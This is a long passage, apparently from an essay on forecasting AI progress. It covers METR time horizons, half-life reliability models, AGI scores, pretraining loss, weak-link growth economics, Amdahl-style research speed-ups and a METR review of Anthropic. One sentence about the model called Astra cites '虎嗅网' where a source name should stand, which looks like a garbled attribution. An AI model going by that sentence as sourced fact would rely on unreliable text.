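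Equal multiples of task length may not be equal amounts of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model could cross the first range quickly and then appear to slow down, or the reverse, while improving at a constant rate.

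METR's tasks also differ from most jobs because they have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and don't require context from past conversations with colleagues. Most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed in length, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

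### The half-life model

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. To estimate how much shorter a task has to be for an AI to do it reliably, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model. It assumes that an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. If the AI succeeds half the time on tasks of length T, its success rate on a task of length t is

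2^(−t/T)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and T is the half-life. An AI with a half-life of eight hours has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

For a 99% success rate, 2^(−t/T) must equal 0.99, which gives t = T × log₂(1/0.99), or about T/69. The table applies the formula to an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. Its last column shows how long the AI's developers would take to reach 40 hours at the higher success rate if horizons continued to double every 3.6 months.

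| Success rate | Longest task | Times shorter than the 50% horizon | Wait to reach 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 3.1 | 6 months |
| 90% | 6 hours | 6.6 | 10 months |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 69 | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 693 | 34 months |

After the first few rows, each extra nine of reliability takes another 12 months, the same steady pace as in Karpathy's march of nines. A model that can do a week's work half the time is still almost two years from doing it 99% of the time. Ord's figure was about two years per nine, because horizons were doubling every seven months when he wrote.

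Ord thought a constant failure rate would make sense if long tasks consist of many steps and failing any one step means failing the task. He also took it as a sign that AI agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes. People seem to be better at recovering. In METR's original data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the half-life model predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%.

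Other data support the model in many cases. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared several curves for 36 combinations of model and task, and a constant failure rate per step fitted 28 of them best. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some length and then suddenly got much worse.

Ord's model fits Astra poorly. From a 50% horizon of 12 hours, it predicts an 80% horizon of almost four hours, but 虎嗅网 gives only 70 minutes. A curve of the type METR uses can match both reported horizons, but its predictions elsewhere are very different from Ord's. On that curve, Astra would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 20 seconds, compared with 10 minutes on Ord's. But it would also have about a 10% chance of completing a 500-hour project, while Ord's model gives less than one in a trillion. Neither curve is trustworthy that far from the data. Still, they describe quite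 different AIs. The first would fail at one quick job in 50 but occasionally finish a three-month project, while the second would be dependable on ten-minute tasks but have almost no chance at tasks much longer than a few days.

Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as concluding that the failure rates of AI agents "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao argues that the data can't show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern.

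Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of eight hours. In the first hour, 29% of attempts fail. Among the attempts still going after eight hours, only 9% fail in the next hour. The overall failure rate drops because almost all the attempts at the harder tasks have already failed, even though the failure rate for each task stays the same.

Zhao suggests running each task more than once. Two runs would both succeed 25% of the time if the AI has a 50% chance on every two-hour task, but 50% of the time if it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. In METR's results for tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it has a 50% chance on each of the mixed tasks, two runs would both succeed about 42% of the time.

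Much of what looks like unreliability in AI is an inability to do particular tasks, and trying again won't help with those. An employer who knew which tasks they were could get far more dependable work from AI than its average success rate suggests. But AI's abilities are so uneven that it is often hard to tell which tasks it can't do.

Long tasks also seem to be harder from the start. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao doubled the number of steps in a task and compared accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time, largely because the model had longer lists to read. This conflicts with the half-life model, in which the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task.

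### AGI scores

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a score that expresses progress towards AGI as a percentage. It covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The list comes from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed from decades of test results. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from August 2025, is the latest model they scored, at about 58%.

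A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in late 2028. But both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, so the score would reach 100% by then only if that ability improved rapidly. If it stayed at zero, the score could not rise above 90%.

The score can also flatten while abilities continue to improve. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, because the comparison is with an educated adult rather than a mathematician. AI's advances in mathematics since then could not raise the total.

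A score near 100% wouldn't show whether a system could run a project for six months, how often it made serious mistakes or whether it did what its operators wanted, all of which matter for risk and usefulness. The score also uses an educated adult as its benchmark, and no such adult has the combined skills of a surgeon, a tax lawyer and a hacker. A system with a perfect score might therefore not meet the stricter definition of AGI as matching skilled people at nearly everything.

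### Pretraining loss in 2026

Until recently, outsiders had little information about whether progress from pretraining itself was slowing. In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all on the same sample of its own code.

The measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to the fourth. They take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for the other words and average the results. A model that always gave the right word a 50% chance would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would score 0.51, so a lower score is better.

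*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. That means the typical probability a model assigns to the right answer used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

This is hard to reconcile with a plateau in pretraining, but the change of pace may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, recent progress is unusually fast because it is making up for unusually slow years. Extending METR's two lines from the start of 2022 to November 2026 gives an average fall of about 0.04 a year, only twice the old rate.

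There may also be a measurement problem. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used little test data and has changed how its models divide text into pieces, which affects the score.

Loss has also been a poor guide to ability over short periods. As Mowshowitz points out, it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Loss alone would have suggested a plateau during the years in which AI went from struggling with school mathematics competitions to gold-medal standard. Most of that improvement came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of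 capabilities. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and cautioned that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Loss began to fall seven times as fast, but two broad indexes of capability continued on their existing trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that some models gain more than others when allowed to produce more output.

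Even a real acceleration in capability could be temporary. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's rate of progress on one of these indexes roughly doubled in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. These single jumps might mean that each company switched to large-scale training in reasoning and then settled into a faster but steady pace, which would explain the acceleration without AI's growing contribution to AI research.

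### Famous proofs and ordinary office work

The best evidence against a ceiling set by human data comes from mathematics, where AI has produced answers it could not have copied from its training data because no human had found them. Genewein and colleagues list several from 2026. AI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It also produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems, and a proposed proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups.

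These examples are much weaker evidence about work without a clear right answer. Mathematics is an almost ideal subject for reinforcement learning because software can check every step of a formal proof. Another example, translating 500,000 lines of software from one programming language to another in less than two weeks, is similar because engineers can run the new version and see whether it works.

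Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*). No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, though the two are roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

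METR found a similar gap in its November update. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on such open-ended tasks.

These results fit the feedback explanation well, but they don't show a plateau. Epoch measured performance at only one moment, and 82% could be where progress stops or a point that models pass in six months. The standard set by Epoch's staff is also demanding, and two Claude models matched a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. Repeating the same test on the next few generations of models would be far more informative than any single result.

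### Why human level need not be a stopping point

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year. Each year, chips deliver 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms achieve the same results with a third of the computing. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10.

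How much this growth improves AI depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose each equal step in ability needs ten times as much effective computing as the last. At current growth rates, AI would take one step a year. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply effective computing by 4.5 each year. Each step would then take about 18 months, so progress would slow noticeably but not plateau.

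Other frictions could be more serious. Genewein and colleagues write that today's models still have trouble learning continually, planning robustly and handling very long inputs, and that fixing this may require new methods that nobody can predict the timing of. Some experiments also can't be sped up. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a biologist still has to wait for lab mice to mature.

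But most of these limits have no particular connection with human ability. A shortage of chips might stop progress far below human level or far above it, so it would be a coincidence if it did so just short of AGI. Reliance on human data and human judgement is different, because it could slow progress near the level of the people who supply them. If there is a plateau near human level, it is therefore most likely in work that only people can assess, while AI continues to improve at tasks such as mathematics and hacking, where a computer can check the result.

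Software would keep its advantages in copying and speed even if no model ever became smarter than a skilled person. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of running a workload fell fourfold each year, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. A model that never improved would still fail at the same tasks, but almost anyone could afford to run a million copies of it on the tasks it could do.

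## Why economic gains may come late and steeply

AI that keeps improving at mathematics and programming but lags at other work could change the economy much less than its test scores suggest. The difference depends on how much the lagging tasks limit everything else. Economists use the term "weak link" for a necessary task that limits a whole process because it improves slowly. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger. It broke apart in 1986 after cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed its booster rockets, and better engines would not have saved it.

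### A firm with three tasks

Suppose a firm has to design, build and install every kitchen it sells, and can handle only 100 kitchens a month at each step. If AI removes the limit on design, the firm still sells only 100 kitchens a month, because it can't build or install any more than before.

Most firms have a little more flexibility than that. With unlimited design work, for example, this one could draw up plans detailed enough that the builders waste less time. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, more of one input can't make up for less of another at all. When σ is anywhere below one, every task is essential, so output stays limited as long as any one task is limited.

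The standard formula for such a firm is

output = (D^r + B^r + I^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

D, B and I are the amounts of design, building and installation. When σ is 0.5, r is −1. A firm with 300 units of each task then produces 1/(1/300 + 1/300 + 1/300), or 100 kitchens. Doubling the design work raises this to 120, and unlimited design work raises it to 150. If building becomes unlimited too, output reaches 300, and if installation does as well, output has no limit.

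The three tasks play the same role in the formula, yet automating the first adds 50 kitchens and automating the second adds 150. When σ is 0.2, the tasks are much poorer substitutes for one another. Automating the first then raises the firm's output from 100 kitchens to 111, and automating the second raises it to 132. Almost all of the gain comes only when the third is automated.

### The gain from unlimited work

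The same reasoning works for a whole economy. In a competitive market, the share of income that goes to design is D^r divided by output^r. Call this share s. Because r is negative, D^r shrinks to zero as D grows without limit, which leaves only the other tasks' terms. Those add up to a fraction 1 − s of the original total, so

(new output)^r = (1 − s) × (old output)^r

Taking the 1/r power of both sides shows that output has been multiplied by

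(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use this formula to estimate how much unlimited AI would raise output. The table gives the factor by which output would be multiplied.

| Share of income earned by the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.005 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.19 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.78 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.16 |

This is the steepening curve from the discussion of "asymptotic" impact. In the middle column, the first 90 percentage points of automation multiply output by ten, and the next nine multiply it by ten again. The right-hand column has the same shape but rises far later. Each halving of the remaining share raises output by only 19%, so output doesn't reach ten times its starting level until 99.99% of the economy is unlimited.

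Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so if σ is 0.5, an infinite supply of perfect software would make the country about 2% richer, according to Jones (2026) in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all the work a person could do remotely with a computer accounts for a third of GDP. An unlimited supply of that work would raise GDP by less than a fifth at their preferred σ of 0.3, but would more than triple it at a σ of 0.75.

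Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a later calculation by Jones in which cognitive work makes up half of the economy's inputs. The gain is still only 19%, which the formula gives for a σ of 0.2.

### What the displaced workers do next

These figures leave out an important gain from moving workers to other tasks. The formula holds the amount of every other task fixed, as if the kitchen firm's designers stopped working. If they retrained as installers, the firm could install more kitchens.

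In the best case, displaced workers are just as productive in their new jobs as the people already doing them. The output of every remaining task then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s), which multiplies the gain in the table by the same factor. For a σ of 0.2 and a share of 90%, the total gain rises from 1.78 times to almost 18 times. Jones and Tonetti's figure for remote work rises from under a fifth to nearly four-fifths.

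The toy model of a job with 100 steps relied entirely on this effect. Its steps were strictly necessary (σ = 0), and output doubled only because the person spent the time saved on the steps the AI couldn't do.

Few accountants could become equally good electricians within a few years, so the real gain should lie between the two extremes. That range is wide enough that retraining could matter as much as σ. Jones and Tonetti's simulations of future growth do let people move to the tasks that remain.

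### Evidence on σ

Nobody has measured σ directly for the tasks that AI might take over. Jones and Tonetti start from estimates of how easily capital can replace labour. A review of many studies puts that elasticity at 0.3, and two recent papers put it at 0.4 to 0.5 and at 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates are probably too high for σ, because they include the effect of firms handing whole tasks to machines.

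Computing's share of income is also consistent with σ being below one. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have used it for more and more of their work, and its share of income would have risen sharply. Instead, the share rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, as the price of computing fell faster than its use grew.

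The historical data is good evidence about computers that people had to program for each task. A system that can learn most jobs might be a better substitute for the tasks around it, but the data can't show whether it would be.

### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti also estimated how much of past growth came from handing tasks to machines. In their model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms switch to the machine once it costs no more than the person. The costs are equal at that point, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people.

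Official statistics cover output and incomes, but not which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. They had it list 100 or more essential tasks for each industry, limited to tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

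Next they imagined that machines had improved just as fast since 1950 but had never taken over another task. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain, would have been at least 87% lower. Productivity actually grew by 1.2% a year, reaching about 2.4 times its 1950 level after 73 years. Without new automation, it would have risen by at most about 12% over the same period.

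A fixed set of machines matters less and less as the machines improve. A loom that is a thousand times faster makes cloth so cheap that people spend hardly anything on weaving, so further improvements save them almost nothing. In the frozen economy, capital's share of income is roughly zero by 2023, compared with an actual share of 42% that year.

The 87% depends heavily on its inputs, and falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. If the true rate of automation were half of what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people would drop from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and very little of the result would be certain. In a disclaimer in their January version, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's estimates the key "weak link" in the results.

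### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. More output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. They ran the March 2026 version with two sets of assumptions.

If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, annual growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model no longer describes a real economy at that point.

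Which of these futures occurs depends on how much further growth each gain produces. Suppose a 1% rise in total output pays for research that eventually raises output per person by a further Φ%. Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below one and keeps accelerating if Φ is above one. Yudkowsky's nuclear pile had the same kind of threshold. Jones and Tonetti calculate a Φ of 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for the computer industry.

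Past automation rates therefore put the economy very close to the threshold. In their rough version of the formula, Φ reaches one when machines take over about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year, and ChatGPT's estimate for private business was 1.7%. The measurement is too crude to show which side of the threshold the economy is on, but that matters little for the next few decades because growth changes very slowly when Φ is near one. With Φ at 0.95, growth would reach 19% a year, but only after a very long time.

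Whether machines ever take over the last few tasks hardly affects the historical scenario until much later. Jones and Tonetti compared a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which a small fraction of tasks always requires people, such as calming a dementia patient at night or running a kindergarten class. Growth eventually explodes in the first and falls back towards 0.5% a year in the second, but GDP in the two futures is indistinguishable for about 75 years.

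The estimates have changed with each version. In the January version, freezing automation eliminated essentially all productivity growth, and the gain in income by 2060 was 19%. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), notes from a February talk, attributes about half of past growth to automation. In May, Jones's slides showed growth reaching 13% in 2040 if all machines improved like computers, up from just under 10% in March. The finding that weak links delay the acceleration has been more stable, though the model assumes weak links from the start.

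Other economists expect even less. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists about a world in which, by 2030, AI works at the level of highly competent chief executives and robots can handle any home or factory. On average, they gave this scenario a 14% chance. The median economist predicted growth of 3.5% a year in it, compared with 2.5% overall. Since the scenario includes such capable robots, a shortage of manual labor can't be the main reason for the low forecast.

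### Objections from people who expect faster growth

Dominic Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that there is nothing particularly "AI" about Jones and Tonetti's model. He was responding to the January version, but his objections also apply to the later ones.

The model treats innovation as a general stock of ideas that improves every task, whereas in practice companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. They would have a large incentive to do so. If machines did everything except install kitchens, most of the kitchen industry's income would go to installers, and a robot that replaced them would be worth almost as much as the industry. But a large incentive does not always lead to a quick solution. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years since the American government's 2005 desert race for driverless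 vehicles, despite the obvious reward for whoever succeeded.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers, AI systems that do a person's tasks and whose number grows with investment. The human workforce grows by perhaps 1% a year, while a company can double its digital workforce by buying more chips. Jones and Tonetti's model already lets capital do any task at which it is good enough, so having more digital workers would not by itself remove weak links. They would have to be good at many of the remaining tasks at once. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how general AI will be.

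A third suggestion is that people and AI might do the bottleneck tasks together. An electrician still has to rewire the house, but AI could find the fault and plan the job. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their remaining tasks by just 0.5% a year. If some tasks always need people, the whole economy eventually grows at that rate. If AI helped people improve by 3% a year instead, the economy could grow faster than it does today, even with permanent bottlenecks.

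Coey also objects that the model does not account for AI improving AI research in particular, because it does not distinguish between kinds of ideas. Such self-improvement could let AI do the last tasks much sooner, although AI research may have its own bottlenecks. Finally, he doubts that parameters fitted to past decades will still hold, because AI may help scientists in every field combine earlier work and choose what to study. He concedes that extensions are far easier to suggest than to build.

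Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes the timing. It predicts general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It argues that σ matters little once people are no longer the weak link, and that energy becomes the next limit. The prediction depends on extending METR's time-horizon trend from software to physical work, which is a large extrapolation.

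### GATE

Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) links three calculations. Investment in chips and research produces effective computing power. That computing power determines how many tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available for each task. Those workers raise output, some of which pays for more chips.

The number of digital workers at a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount needed to match one person. In the model's default settings, the easiest tasks need 10^15 operations per worker each year and the hardest need 10^24. The model starts in 2025 with 10^28 operations a year for running AI, which would be enough for ten trillion digital workers at the easiest task. At the hardest, it would be enough for only 10,000, even if AI already knew how to do the task, so more chips are extremely valuable.

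GATE's default scenario has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, according to Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. World growth is normally about 3%. The result may seem surprising, because GATE also has weak links, with a σ below one between the tasks that people do. It gets much faster growth for several reasons:

- AI eventually automates every task, so no weak link among them is permanent.
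- Displaced workers move instantly to the remaining tasks in the default setting. Users can switch to the opposite extreme, in which they never work again.
- AI can do physical work without robots.
- The elasticity between labour and everything else, including machinery and land, is exactly one. Enough digital labour can therefore make up for any shortage of land.
- An all-knowing planner chooses how much to invest.

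Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* puts the planner's optimal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, and compares it with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data centres. Investing that much is worthwhile in the model because the potential gain is also large, as the world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year. Actual investment was so much lower that the forecast for 2027 no longer applies, even if everything else in the model is right.

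Some of GATE's simplifications lower its growth estimates instead of raising them. For example, it leaves out all technological progress outside AI, including any discoveries that AI makes in other fields. In *Announcing GATE*, Epoch AI advises against treating the results as predictions. *On Not Feeling the AGI* criticises GATE for omitting legal and social obstacles, which would matter most if AI progress turned out to be gradual. In a review for Epoch, the economist Ben Golub called some of GATE's cost assumptions controversial but valued having explicit formulas to argue about.

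GATE and the Jones–Tonetti model therefore differ less in how they treat weak links than in how soon they assume AI will remove them. Other models that assume full automation also produce very fast growth. *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises one by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years. In that model, growth rises to about 18% a year, and wages fall by about 85% because human labour is no longer scarce.

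### Physical work

Robots may be much harder to build than AI that works on a computer. Moravec's paradox is the observation that calculation is easy for machines and hard for people, while walking is the reverse. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this paradox to a growth model in which AI can do any job with enough computing power.

In Bara's example, matching an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as matching an hour of cognitive work. Computing power grows by 22% a year, so AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work only after 92. Between those two points, people who do physical work earn half of all income.

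The dates are not much use as forecasts. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power has recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that rate the 92 years would shrink to eight. The example also has only about 500,000 workers. Something other than computing may hold robots back, since people also have to build the hands and motors and collect the training data.

Bara's example also has a σ of one between cognitive and physical work. With that value, the economy grows by about 10% a year as computing power increases, even if machines never do physical work. The bottleneck protects workers' incomes but does little to stop growth. If σ were 0.2, growth would fade as physical work became the limit. The slow-growth case therefore requires both physical tasks that stay hard to automate and a low σ between those tasks and cognitive ones.

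Robots would not remove every limit either. Conversable Economist points out that AI can't create land or natural resources.

### Near-AGI with and without robots

AGI, as usually defined, covers only cognitive work, so even a true AGI could leave much of the economy unautomated. This changes the comparison between AGI and a system that falls slightly short of it.

Suppose cognitive work earns half of all income, σ is 0.2 and people still do all the physical work. Under the formula, without any retraining, an AGI that makes all cognitive work unlimited raises output by 19%. A near-AGI system that does so for nine-tenths of cognitive work, measured by income, raises output by 16%, or about 85% of the AGI's gain. With a σ of 0.5, the gains are 100% and 82%, so the proportion is similar.

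Now suppose that robots already do all the physical work. The near-AGI system leaves only 5% of the economy to people, and output roughly doubles. With AGI, human labor no longer limits output, which can keep growing at least until land or energy runs short. Automating the last tenth of cognitive work therefore adds far more output than automating the other nine-tenths.

Christiano's premise is that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an impact. This is therefore plausible for total output if AGI arrives before good robots, but only because AGI itself would then have less impact than most people expect. If good robots come first, most of the economic benefit may depend on the last few cognitive tasks. An industry that does almost no physical work, such as software, could reach the point where gains rise steeply well before the rest of the economy.

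Serious harm could come before any of these gains because, as Jones notes, breaking a single link can do great damage.

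## How partly automated AI research could shorten the last stretch

A near-AGI system could have a large effect even if hardly any businesses used it, because its developers could use it in their own research and reach AGI sooner. It could help by doing only part of the research, but the work left to people would limit how much time it saved.

### The speed-up from partial automation

Suppose a research project takes one person 100 days, and an AI can do 90 days' worth of that work ten times as fast. The AI then needs 9 days and the person still needs 10 for the rest, so the project takes 19 days, 5.3 times as fast as before.

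If AI does a fraction f of the work at k times human speed, the general formula is

speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. It is the weak-link model again, for the case where no task can make up for another.

| Share of research time automated (f) | AI works 10 times as fast | AI works infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

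If a project would take a person 100 days, automating half of the work with even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the pace, because the person still needs 50 days for the rest. Going from 90% to 99% automation cuts the person's work from ten days to one. If the AI is infinitely fast, this raises the speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold. If the AI is only ten times as fast as a person, the gain is much smaller, because at 99% automation the AI's own work takes 9.9 of the remaining 10.9 days.

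Whether a near-AGI system is almost as useful for research as AGI depends on its speed. At ten times human speed, a system that does 90% of the work gives more than half the speed-up of one that does everything, but at a thousand times human speed it gives about 1%.

The formula assumes that the person waits while the AI works. A researcher who started another project in the meantime could finish one every 10 days, although each would still take 19 days.

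The share of work that AI does is also hard to infer from output. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers had spent half their time coding and every project needed a fixed amount of code, reducing coding time to zero would have let them finish twice as many projects and write twice as much code. By the same reasoning, an eightfold increase would require them to have spent at least seven-eighths of their time coding. More plausibly, they now write more code for each project. In a note, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) tries several standard economic models and concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old code.

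### When progress feeds on itself

The formula describes a single improvement. A feedback loop could have a larger effect, as better AI does more of the research and that research produces better AI.

Suppose that research becomes s times as fast each time AI's ability doubles, and that each doubling takes d times as much research as the previous one because researchers find the easy improvements first. Each doubling then takes d/s times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if s is greater than d.

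- If s > d, research gets faster more quickly than it gets harder, so progress accelerates.
- If s = d, the two effects cancel and ability doubles at regular intervals.
- If s < d, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress fades.

The table shows how long each doubling takes when s is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| d | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
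| 3 | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

The middle row shows exponential growth, in which the doubling time is constant and ability rises about a thousandfold in ten years. The bottom row shows hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. The intervals 12 + 9 + 6.75 + … add up to 48 months, so ability would become infinite after four years. A limit such as a shortage of chips would stop it first, but growth could still be extremely fast before then.

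Mathematically, if A is the level of ability and c is a constant, all three cases follow

dA/dt = c × A^p, where p = 1 + log₂(s/d)

Growth is exponential when p equals one and hyperbolic when p is above one. Yudkowsky's nuclear pile analogy and Jones and Tonetti's Φ have similar thresholds.

A strictly exponential trend in AI progress is not evidence of a feedback loop, because ordinary growth in spending on chips can produce the same trend. People sometimes use "exponential" more loosely, to mean that progress is accelerating.

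Partial automation makes s smaller. Suppose AI does 90% of the research, and each doubling of ability doubles the AI's speed without letting it take over any more tasks. As its speed goes from 10 to 20 to 40 times that of a person, research goes from 5.3 to 6.9 to 8.2 times the original pace. The first doubling therefore gives an s of 1.31 and the second an s of only 1.18, so the acceleration soon fades. If each doubling also halved the share of work left to people, s would stay close to 2. A near-AGI system can start a lasting acceleration only if its successors keep taking over the remaining human tasks.

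### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson built the best-known early model of this loop in 2023. It measures progress in effective computing power. In the model, as AI becomes able to do more tasks, investors spend more on chips, and AI takes over more of the research into chips and software.

The most important input is how much more effective computing power it takes to train AI that can do all tasks than AI that can do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, which led to the three-year forecast mentioned earlier. Davidson expected AI far beyond human level within roughly another year.

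Crossing a 10,000-fold gap in effective computing power in three years requires growth of about 22-fold a year. At the tenfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate for recent years, it would take four years. So the model can produce a short takeoff without a dramatic acceleration.

The prediction is difficult to check against events. The three years begin when AI could do 20% of tasks, whether or not employers use it for them, and nobody has measured when that happened. A system with uneven enough abilities might also do 60% of tasks before it could do some of the 20% that people find easiest. Davidson was right that investment would rise steeply before AGI. But the model relied on assumptions about how AI would affect research, because there was almost nothing to measure at the time.

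### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

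METR's access was limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked to try unreleased models nor was given the chance. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR plotted each score against the date when most Anthropic employees could first use the model, so that unreleased and public models were on the same timeline. METR then compared the slope of the trend before and after October 2025.

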